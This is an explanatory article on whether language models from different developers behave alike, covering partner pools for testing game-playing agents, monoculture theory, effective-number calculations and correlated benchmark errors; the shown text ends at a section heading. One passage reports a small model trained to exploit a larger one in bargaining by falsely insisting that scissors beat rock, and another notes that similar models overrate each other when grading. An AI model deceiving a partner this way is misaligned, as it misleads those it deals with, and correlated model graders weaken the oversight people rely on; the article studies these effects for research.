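# Behavioral Monoculture Across Language Models from Different Developers

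## Partner pools and the case for mixing developers

Behavioral monoculture occurs when nominally different AI agents act alike, so that having many of them adds little variety. It matters to researchers who test how an AI agent cooperates, bargains or competes, because every such test needs partners for the agent. These partners are usually other large language models, and researchers often pick them from several developers, expecting the mix to behave in varied ways.

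A tester might put an agent through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. The agent plays against six partner models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and does well against all of them. If the six behave in unrelated ways, the tester has six pieces of evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar partners. But if all six open with cooperation, forgive the same offenses and turn hostile at the same provocations, the tester has run nearly the same test six times, and the agent could still do badly against a partner that behaves differently.

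*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched six entrants from four developers in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When they played a game only once, the recent models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. When games were repeated, the entrants' average scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. That spread is about as large as the uncertainty on each score. The same six partners therefore looked nearly uniform in single games and perhaps mildly varied in repeated ones.

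### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at the same time. The table gives the agent's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used these payoffs to compare 25 models from seven developers. The agent earns more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the partner, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. The exact numbers don't matter as long as defecting alone scores highest, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

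Repetition changes the calculation because a player can now punish a defection. Tewolde and colleagues continued their repeated games with probability 0.8 after each round, for an average of five rounds. If the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects from then on, the payoffs above give the agent an expected 15 points for steady cooperation (five rounds at 3) and 9 for defecting from the start (5 once, then an average of four rounds at 1). Against such a partner, steady cooperation earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. A known final round undermines this reasoning. If round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so players have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same applies to every earlier round.

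A partner in a repeated game therefore has both a level of niceness and a response profile, which is what it does after each kind of move by the other player. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Three other games recur in this research. In a coordination game, two players who cannot communicate each pick from the same list and win only if their picks match. With five options, random picking succeeds one time in five, or four times in five if the rule is reversed so that players win by picking differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses; a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, yet human proposers offer about 40 percent on average, according to the studies Affonso cites. In alternating-offer bargaining, the responder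 can make a counter-offer, and the two take turns until they agree or run out of time. Delay usually reduces what the players can win. If the prize loses a tenth of its value with each exchange and there is no deadline, standard theory predicts immediate agreement, with about 53 percent going to the first proposer.

### What a partner pool is for

A partner pool is the set of agents that a tested agent meets during an evaluation. Testers use it to estimate how the agent will do with the partners it will probably meet, and to look for a partner that makes it fail. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives a formula for each purpose. If U(π, σ) is the expected score of agent π with the partners in scenario σ, the estimate is the mean of U over all scenarios in the test, and the search for failure takes the minimum.

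Their measure of regret corrects a flaw in the minimum. Regret is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best score any agent could get with that partner. An agent that defects in all ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, earns 10 points against another constant defector and 14 against tit-for-tat. Its raw score is lower against the defector, but no agent can earn more than 10 there, so its regret is 0. Against tit-for-tat, it could have earned 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, so its regret is 18.

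A pool used for estimation should resemble the partners an agent will meet in deployment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that most of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a reasonable first approximation of those partners. If the six behave alike, the pool is still suitable for estimation, because the agent will encounter the same similarity in deployment.

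The proportions of models in a partner pool can matter as much as which models are in it. In one of the games in *CoopEval*, players decided whether to contribute to a common good and could sign contracts that rewarded contributions. Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of the same six models in which successful models became more common and weaker ones less common, and Qwen3-30B finished second from last.

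The choice of model alone also doesn't determine how a partner behaves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest in which entrants submitted only scaffolding, the code around a language model that manages its memory and prepares its input. The organizers also wrote background players with different strategies, including naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, so the variety among these players didn't depend on the choice of developer.

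The search for failures needs partners that may be rare or may not exist yet. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically against KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, although it did not play Go well itself. A pool of ordinary strong players would not have revealed this weakness so reliably.

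Language models have shown a similar weakness in bargaining. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The two models split coins over several rounds. Each privately held rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand made every coin worth ten times as much to its holder. Both would earn the most over time if they exchanged honest messages. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, and the large model (on a low reasoning setting) gave way. A pool of ready-made assistants is unlikely to include a partner trained to exploit the agent being tested, however many companies supply the models. A pool of six popular models can therefore be adequate for estimating ordinary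 performance but still be far too narrow to find the worst case.

### Why partners might differ, and why they might not

A developer makes a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on example answers and further training on human preferences or on rewards for success. The finished model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a high temperature, one model may cooperate in one run and defect in the next, but both moves come from the same probabilities, so the variation is noise and not evidence of a second disposition, or stable strategic tendency.

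The case for mixing developers starts with the fact that each company assembles its own data, writes its own policy on how the model should behave, and decides what to reward. One would expect these choices to produce differences in behavior. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports such differences in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma: Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's were the most willing to make peace after a betrayal. Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, with Anthropic's four leading models all in the top few points of that range. This is strong evidence against treating all models as alike, but weaker evidence that variety depends on mixing developers. OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent,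 so a tester could get much of the spread from one company's models.

Models from different developers might also be expected to behave alike, because the companies have much in common. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents depend on models with similar training text and designs, and some on the very same model. Post-training may make models more alike if every company rewards the kind of answer people tend to prefer. Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that training on earlier models' written reasoning may be why even the non-reasoning models they tested defected in one-shot games. These reasons are all plausible, but that doesn't establish how strong each one is.

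Researchers can look for such likeness by comparing self-play, in which a model plays a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which it plays a different model. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play between separate training runs of one method as an easy check. They reasoned that agents that cannot work with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to work with unfamiliar ones. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether partners from the same method are an adequate substitute for agents that other people build. They varied the code of the Other-Play method to imitate independent builders and kept eleven working versions. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding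 simulated builders therefore made no measurable difference when all of them used the same method. The experiment covered a single game and a method meant to produce compatible agents, so it shows that this can happen but not whether it happens with language models.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams that mixed the two scored in between. Earlier game-playing agents, which learned by trial and error, typically scored far worse with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners. The two language models seem to have shared enough conventions to play together without having trained together, although one pairing is weak evidence.

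### Average behavior and correlated behavior

Much of the disagreement about whether models are alike comes from merging two questions: whether models differ in their average behavior, and whether they depart from their averages in the same situations. An invented example shows the difference. Its entries are the percentage of the time each model cooperates.

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
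|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| After the partner defects | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| After the partner resumes cooperation | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Last round | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 30 | 70 |

B's cooperation rate is 40 points below A's in every row, so a ranking by overall cooperation would place A and B far apart, while A and C would look the same. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly in step), and it ignores constant gaps like the one between A and B. The correlation is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C.

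A pool of A and B has some variety, since the agent meets one friendly partner and one rather hostile one, but both partners respond to events in the same way. Suppose the tested agent has a weakness that shows only when a partner is more generous after a betrayal than it was at the start. C would expose this weakness, but A and B would not, and neither would ten more copies of A made more or less friendly overall.

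Behavioral monoculture is a matter of degree. It is complete when models have the same average behavior and deviate from it together, and partial when their averages differ but they still deviate together. A wide range of average cooperation rates rules out complete monoculture but doesn't show whether there is partial monoculture.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found something close to the partial kind in a trading task. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and fitted a separate rule to each model, relating its trades to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The models' deviations from their own rules were correlated, strongly enough that averaging over any number of similar models would remove only about half of the deviations' variance. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to the correlation,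 though 21 pairs of models are too few to exclude a modest effect. In a separate simulation, three models differed plainly in how aggressively they traded on a given price gap, so models can evidently differ in their average behavior even when their deviations from it are correlated.

It is harder to say how much of that sharing should count as monoculture. The fitted rules used only the price gap, so the behavior they leave unexplained includes reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, which competent traders might share for good reasons. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline the researcher chooses. The paper discusses right and wrong answers, but the argument also applies to games. Suppose two partners each cooperate in 80 percent of situations. If they chose independently, they should make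 the same choice 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose cooperation is the obvious move in half of the situations, so both always cooperate there, while in the other half each cooperates independently 60 percent of the time. Each still cooperates 80 percent of the time overall, but they now agree 76 percent of the time, and the extra agreement comes entirely from differences between the situations.

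The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case of this. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so when models from four developers all defect, their agreement may reflect the payoffs more than any habit the models share. The tester still gets almost no variety from such a pool. If the payoffs are the cause, models from another company may also defect, so changing the game might help more than replacing the partners.

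## Theory: how much variety another developer can add

The variety that a partner from another company adds to a pool depends on what the companies' models have in common. Much of the relevant theory comes from outside game playing, and it starts with firms that use the same software to help decide whom to hire.

### Two firms, one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that one vendor sells to everybody. The evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

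Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm and still make worse hires in total than if both had used their evaluators. An invented example, simpler than the paper's ranking models, shows how. Three candidates, Ann, Bob and Cy, are worth 10, 4 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 60 percent of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The algorithm does the same but is right 64 percent of the time.

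If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ann and Bob when it is right (worth 14) and Cy and Bob when it is wrong (worth 4), for an average of 10.4. Two evaluators are both right 36 percent of the time and both wrong 16 percent of the time. In the other 48 percent they disagree, and the firms hire Ann and Cy (worth 10). The average is then 10.48, slightly more than with the more accurate algorithm, because both firms miss Ann only 16 percent of the time with evaluators, compared with 36 percent with the algorithm.

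Neither firm can fix this alone. The table gives the average value of a firm's own hire.

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its evaluator** | 5.24 | 5.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 5.54 | 5.20 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. This prisoner's dilemma exists only if the algorithm is right between about 63.2 and 64.8 percent of the time. A more accurate algorithm would be worth using even when both firms share it.

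The theorem covers any ranking method that meets two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top applicant on each is worth more, on average, than its runner-up. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of evaluator accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that creates the trap.

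The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' evaluators. If one firm uses the algorithm, the other does better with its own evaluator, because a new ranking is better than what remains of one its rival has already picked from. Kleinberg and Raghavan then raise the algorithm's accuracy until the other firm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. At that point, each firm does as well when both use the algorithm as it would using an evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. Each would do better if both used evaluators, because a rival with an evaluator is weaker competition. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, both firms adopt it but are still worse off than if both had used evaluators.

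The loss can be small or zero. It is about 4 percent in one of their examples, and under one standard model of ranking (Plackett–Luce) sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how large the loss can be. If the applicants' values are not negative and each ranking is more likely to order any two applicants correctly than wrongly, self-interested firms always achieve at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice.

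A partner pool differs from a labor market, but the main lesson still applies. A second source is valuable for its independence as well as its quality, so a tester who picks the six strongest models may get less variety than one who includes some weaker, more unusual ones. However, the theorem compares only identical rankings with fully independent ones, and models from different developers fall somewhere between the two.

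### Sharing parts of a system

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from identical systems to systems that share parts. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with the same training data or pretrained model will fail the same people more often. The paper measures this as the rate at which all the systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers, independent failures would leave 1 percent refused by both. If the actual figure is 3 percent, the ratio is 3.

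To test the effect of shared data, they trained sets of simple classifiers on credit and census records. The classifiers in a set learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, with some exceptions, but error rates stayed nearly identical, so checking only each classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the effect.

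Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. On photographs of faces, classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on one shared image model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the shared model's broad training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the small face dataset. On text, results were most alike when only a new output layer was trained on top of the frozen shared model. Yet changing less than 0.1 percent of the shared model's parameters made outcomes about as varied as changing all of them. So the amount two systems share is a poor guide to how alike they will be, and what developers do after pretraining could matter a great deal.

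Some shared failures can be reduced by collecting more data but not by training more models on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a single dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants includes nobody from that group 37 percent of the time. Models trained on a sample that misses the group have no evidence about it, so ten of them may well reject its members just as one would. A sample of 5,000 applicants misses the group less than 1 percent of the time.

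More models help if the failure comes from chance in the training process, such as the random starting point. When most training runs on the same data get a case right, several runs seldom all get it wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that the rate of joint failure can then shrink exponentially with the number of runs, provided the learning method gives stable answers across samples once its random choices are fixed.

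They also consider models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Suppose half of all possible pretrained models lead to an error on some input 40 percent of the time, and the other half never do. Two models built on separately chosen pretrained models both fail 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Two built on the same one both fail 8 percent of the time (half of 0.4 × 0.4). All these results concern yes-or-no classifiers with a correct answer, so they apply to strategic behavior only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because if a style of bargaining hardly appears in the text that every developer trains on, another developer's model is unlikely to add it.

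### The variance that averaging cannot remove

Shared parts make partners' behavior correlated, and a short calculation shows how that correlation affects a pool. A partner's departure is the gap between what it does in a situation and what its usual behavior would predict. Suppose each of N partners has departures with variance σ², and the departures of any two partners have correlation ρ.

The variance of the average departure is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

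Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the number of partners grows, but ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding similar partners cannot bring the variance below ρσ². In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, ρσ² was 0.010 and the variance of a single model was 0.021, so averaging would remove only about half of the variance.

The same formula gives the effective number of partners, meaning how many fully independent partners would carry the same information. The average of m independent partners has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above, for a pool of n partners, gives:

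Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling (1965). As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6. Groups of five counted as nearly 2 on average.

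### Splitting the correlation by developer

Ross and colleagues divide each departure into three parts: a developer component common to one company's models, a shared component common to all models, and individual noise specific to one agent. They assume that the three parts are uncorrelated and that developer components are independent across companies. Two models from the same company therefore have both the developer and shared components in common, while two models from different companies have only the shared component in common.

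Mixing developers therefore reduces the developer component of the variance but not the shared component. If a pool draws equally on D developers, the variance of its average is the shared variance, plus the developer variance divided by D, plus the individual variance divided by N.

The table illustrates this with invented variances of 0.3 (developer), 0.2 (shared) and 0.5 (individual). They add up to 1, so the effective number is 1 divided by the variance of the average. Nobody has measured these variances for strategic behavior.

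| Pool | Developer | Shared | Individual | Variance of average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten partners, one developer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Six partners, three developers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Ten partners, five developers | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Ten partners, ten developers | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| No limit on partners or developers | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

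The formula with ρ gives the same results. For example, with five developers, 5 of the 45 pairs come from the same developer and have a correlation of 0.5, while the other 40 have a correlation of 0.2. The average correlation is 0.233, so the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.233) ≈ 3.2.

In this example, the first few developers provide most of the benefit. Three partners from three companies count as 2.1 independent partners, which is more than the limit of 2 for any number of partners from one company. Going from five developers to ten adds less than 0.4 of an independent partner.

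This result depends heavily on the two variances. If the developer variance were 0.1 and the shared variance 0.4, ten partners from ten developers would count as only 2.2. If the developer variance were 0.45 and the shared variance 0.05, they would count as 6.9. In all three cases, two models from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, so a tester who studied only one company's models could not tell how much mixing developers would help.

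The individual part may include both a model's lasting quirks and randomness in how it picks its words, but only the quirks are real variety. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 is such randomness, and the tester removes it by running every partner many times. The remaining variance is 0.7, so the correlation between developers rises from 0.2 to 0.29 and the ceiling falls from 5 partners to 3.5.

The shared component can also come from outside the models. Ross and colleagues say that in their simulated market it came mainly from the starting conditions. All agents began with the same holdings, so they reached limits on cash or stock at similar times and reacted in similar ways. A tester can reduce this kind of similarity by varying the scenarios while keeping the same partners.

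### If developers are not independent

The most doubtful assumption in the split is that developer components are independent. It fails if one company trains its model on text written by another company's model, because the trained model picks up some of the other's habits. If the developer components in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between models from different companies would rise from 0.2 to 0.35. Ten partners from ten developers would then count as 2.4 independent partners instead of 3.6.

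Some pairs of models are far more alike than their makers' public statements suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22 percent of the questions, and on 99.87 percent of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. This was an extreme case, but it shows that different company names don't guarantee even slightly different behavior.

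Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found little sign of a developer component among leading models that judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. If these averages are representative, mixing companies would add no more independence than mixing one company's models. But three Gemini models are weak evidence for this, and the study measured errors in judging, not strategic choices.

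The same experiment suggests that grouping models by capability can be more useful than grouping them by developer. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open-weight models. Six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised the count to 3.8. Part of this gain is probably noise, because the small models were right about 66 percent of the time on a task where guessing gives 50 percent, and errors made by near-guessing look independent. In a partner pool, a model that chooses almost at random is a poor substitute for one with a different strategy.

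### Shared competence and shared bias

Two models can agree because both choose the right answer or because they share a flaw. The correlation is the same in either case, but a shared flaw matters more to a tester. If capable partners all refuse a ruinous deal, the pool loses little realism, because capable partners outside the test will refuse it too. But if similar post-training makes them all forgive betrayal too quickly, the test won't show how an agent would do with a human or a specially trained model, who may not forgive.

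A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Twenty firms each ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none (0.75 to the 20th power). Twenty applications thus gave about the same chance of at least one interview as five or six independent ones. But some applicants are unsuited to a given job, and good screeners should agree about them, so this gap is not a measure of bias.

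One remedy is to build each question's difficulty into the baseline for expected agreement. Jo and colleagues did this with two large sets of benchmark results, estimating difficulty from the models' own answers. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative. When they repeated the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, the correlation nearly disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. If every model in a set fails on the same questions, the method classes those questions as hard and counts the shared failure as expected. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

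Much more of the correlation remains when difficulty is measured in other ways. Kohli measured it by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. On the main dataset, the nine judges' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, against the 94 percent expected of independent judges with the same error rates, and difficulty explained only 7 percent of that shortfall. With finer grades of difficulty, it explained at most about a third on any of the datasets. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well small models did. Controlling for it barely changed the correlation among leading models on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Both measures may miss some difficulty, because questions that are easy for people or small models can still be genuinely confusing for large ones. Even so, difficulty alone seems unlikely to account for the correlation on these judging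 tasks.

Games rarely have a known correct answer, so the distinction is even harder to draw there. Agreement is better evidence of a common habit when several moves are defensible than when one is obvious, such as defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### What the effective number leaves out

Ten partners could each cooperate in 95 percent of rounds, whatever the other player does, and defect independently of one another in the rest. Their departures would have a correlation of 0, so the formula would count them as ten independent partners, even though all ten treat the tested agent the same way and none ever retaliates against it or exploits it.

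The formula measures how precisely a pool estimates an average, and here the average is 95 percent cooperation no matter how many such partners join. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about numerical estimates. If every estimate is expected to be too high by the same amount, averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

Replacing one of the ten with a partner that always defects would greatly improve the test. The formula cannot measure this improvement because a constant defector never varies its behavior, so its correlation with the others is undefined.

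Independent draws can also miss rare types of partner. If one potential partner in twenty is a ruthless exploiter, ten draws will miss that type 60 percent of the time, and it takes 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent.

Two pools of partners can also have the same effective number but be grouped differently. Ten partners might all have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, or form two camps of five with a correlation of 0.45 inside each camp and none between them. Both pools have an effective number of 3.6, but they need different fixes. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

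The effective number also depends on what one measures. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with human annotators on three language tasks. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent humans when judged by how closely it reproduced the spread of human answers, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when judged by the variety of the models' errors. An effective number for overall cooperation may likewise differ from one for responses to betrayal, so a tester has to say which behavior the number describes.

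To find an agent's weaknesses, it may be better to consider the best response to each possible partner than to count partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) take this approach in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, where partners add useful variety if they call for different responses. Their work concerns cooperative teams, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the idea matters more widely. A partner that always cooperates and one that always defects behave in opposite ways, yet the best reply to both is to defect in every round. An agent that always defects would therefore get a perfect result against this pair, but it does badly against tit-for-tat.

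## Benchmark errors and open-ended answers compared across developers

Researchers have compared different companies' models far more often on exam questions and writing tasks than in games. Some of these studies cover hundreds of models, so they can separate the developer's effect from other influences better than a tournament with six entrants can. Researchers check whether models make the same mistakes on tasks with a right answer and whether they come up with the same ideas on open-ended requests.

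### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. They also analyzed the answers of 349 openly available models to 12,032 harder questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

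When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picking predicts.

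Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If three quarters of errors on a question with three wrong options went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two models with nothing else in common would choose the same wrong option 59 percent of the time when both erred (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The HELM figure therefore shows that models choose the same wrong options, but not that the cause is peculiar to language models, since human test-takers might choose them too.

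Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models matters when the others stay the same. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed on about 74 percent of the questions they both missed, compared with about 62 percent for two models of average accuracy from the same company.

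Sharing a developer had a larger effect on Hugging Face, where it added 6.6 points. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5. There is no architecture estimate for HELM because companies often keep the designs of their commercial models secret. In a third test, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

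HELM more closely matches a pool of leading commercial models because it includes the GPT and Claude families. Its results suggest that a tester who replaces a second model from one company with an equally accurate model from another should expect only slightly fewer shared mistakes on average. Some pairs are far from that average. For example, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both missed.

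Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to grade the others, so a wrong answer counted as correct if it matched the grader's own. Each grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The same problem could arise when a tester asks one model to judge how well another has played.

### Adjusting for chance and difficulty

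*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, takes a different approach. Their measure, CAPA, covers all questions and removes the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. Measures of this kind generally have the form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If the models agree on 79 percent, their CAPA score is 0.39, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that both split their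 probability between the same two answers count as partly alike even if their final choices differ.

With this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Because both studies found this link with accuracy, it is unlikely to be a quirk of either measure.

Neither measure accounts for differences in question difficulty. Jo and colleagues' difficulty correction removes most of the apparent excess agreement, but it can also hide real similarity. When they applied it to 40 random forests, which are classifiers that all combine decision trees in much the same way, the correlation between the forests almost vanished. It reappeared when they added other types of classifier.

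### Forecasts

Forecasting questions have no tempting wrong options, since the forecaster gives a probability instead of choosing from a list. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro concluded that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

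The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95 percent confident. Removing the flagged questions, 27 percent of the total, only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter misses leaks that reached only one or two of the models, but leakage doesn't seem to drive the result.

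The definition of error is a bigger problem. All three errors contain the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even when the forecasts don't. Suppose two forecasters give unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625. The only thing the errors share is the outcome, so their correlation is:

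0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

Two forecasters with nothing in common would thus appear slightly more alike than Spiro's models. The example is fairly close to the real case. On the questions that passed the leak filter, GPT-4o and Gemini scored barely better than someone who always answers 50 percent.

Spiro compares the models' correlations with values of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. A fairer comparison would apply the same formula to individual people who answered the same 568 questions. Until someone makes that comparison, the high correlations are weak evidence that the three companies' models forecast alike. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence.

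### Between uniformity and arbitrary variety

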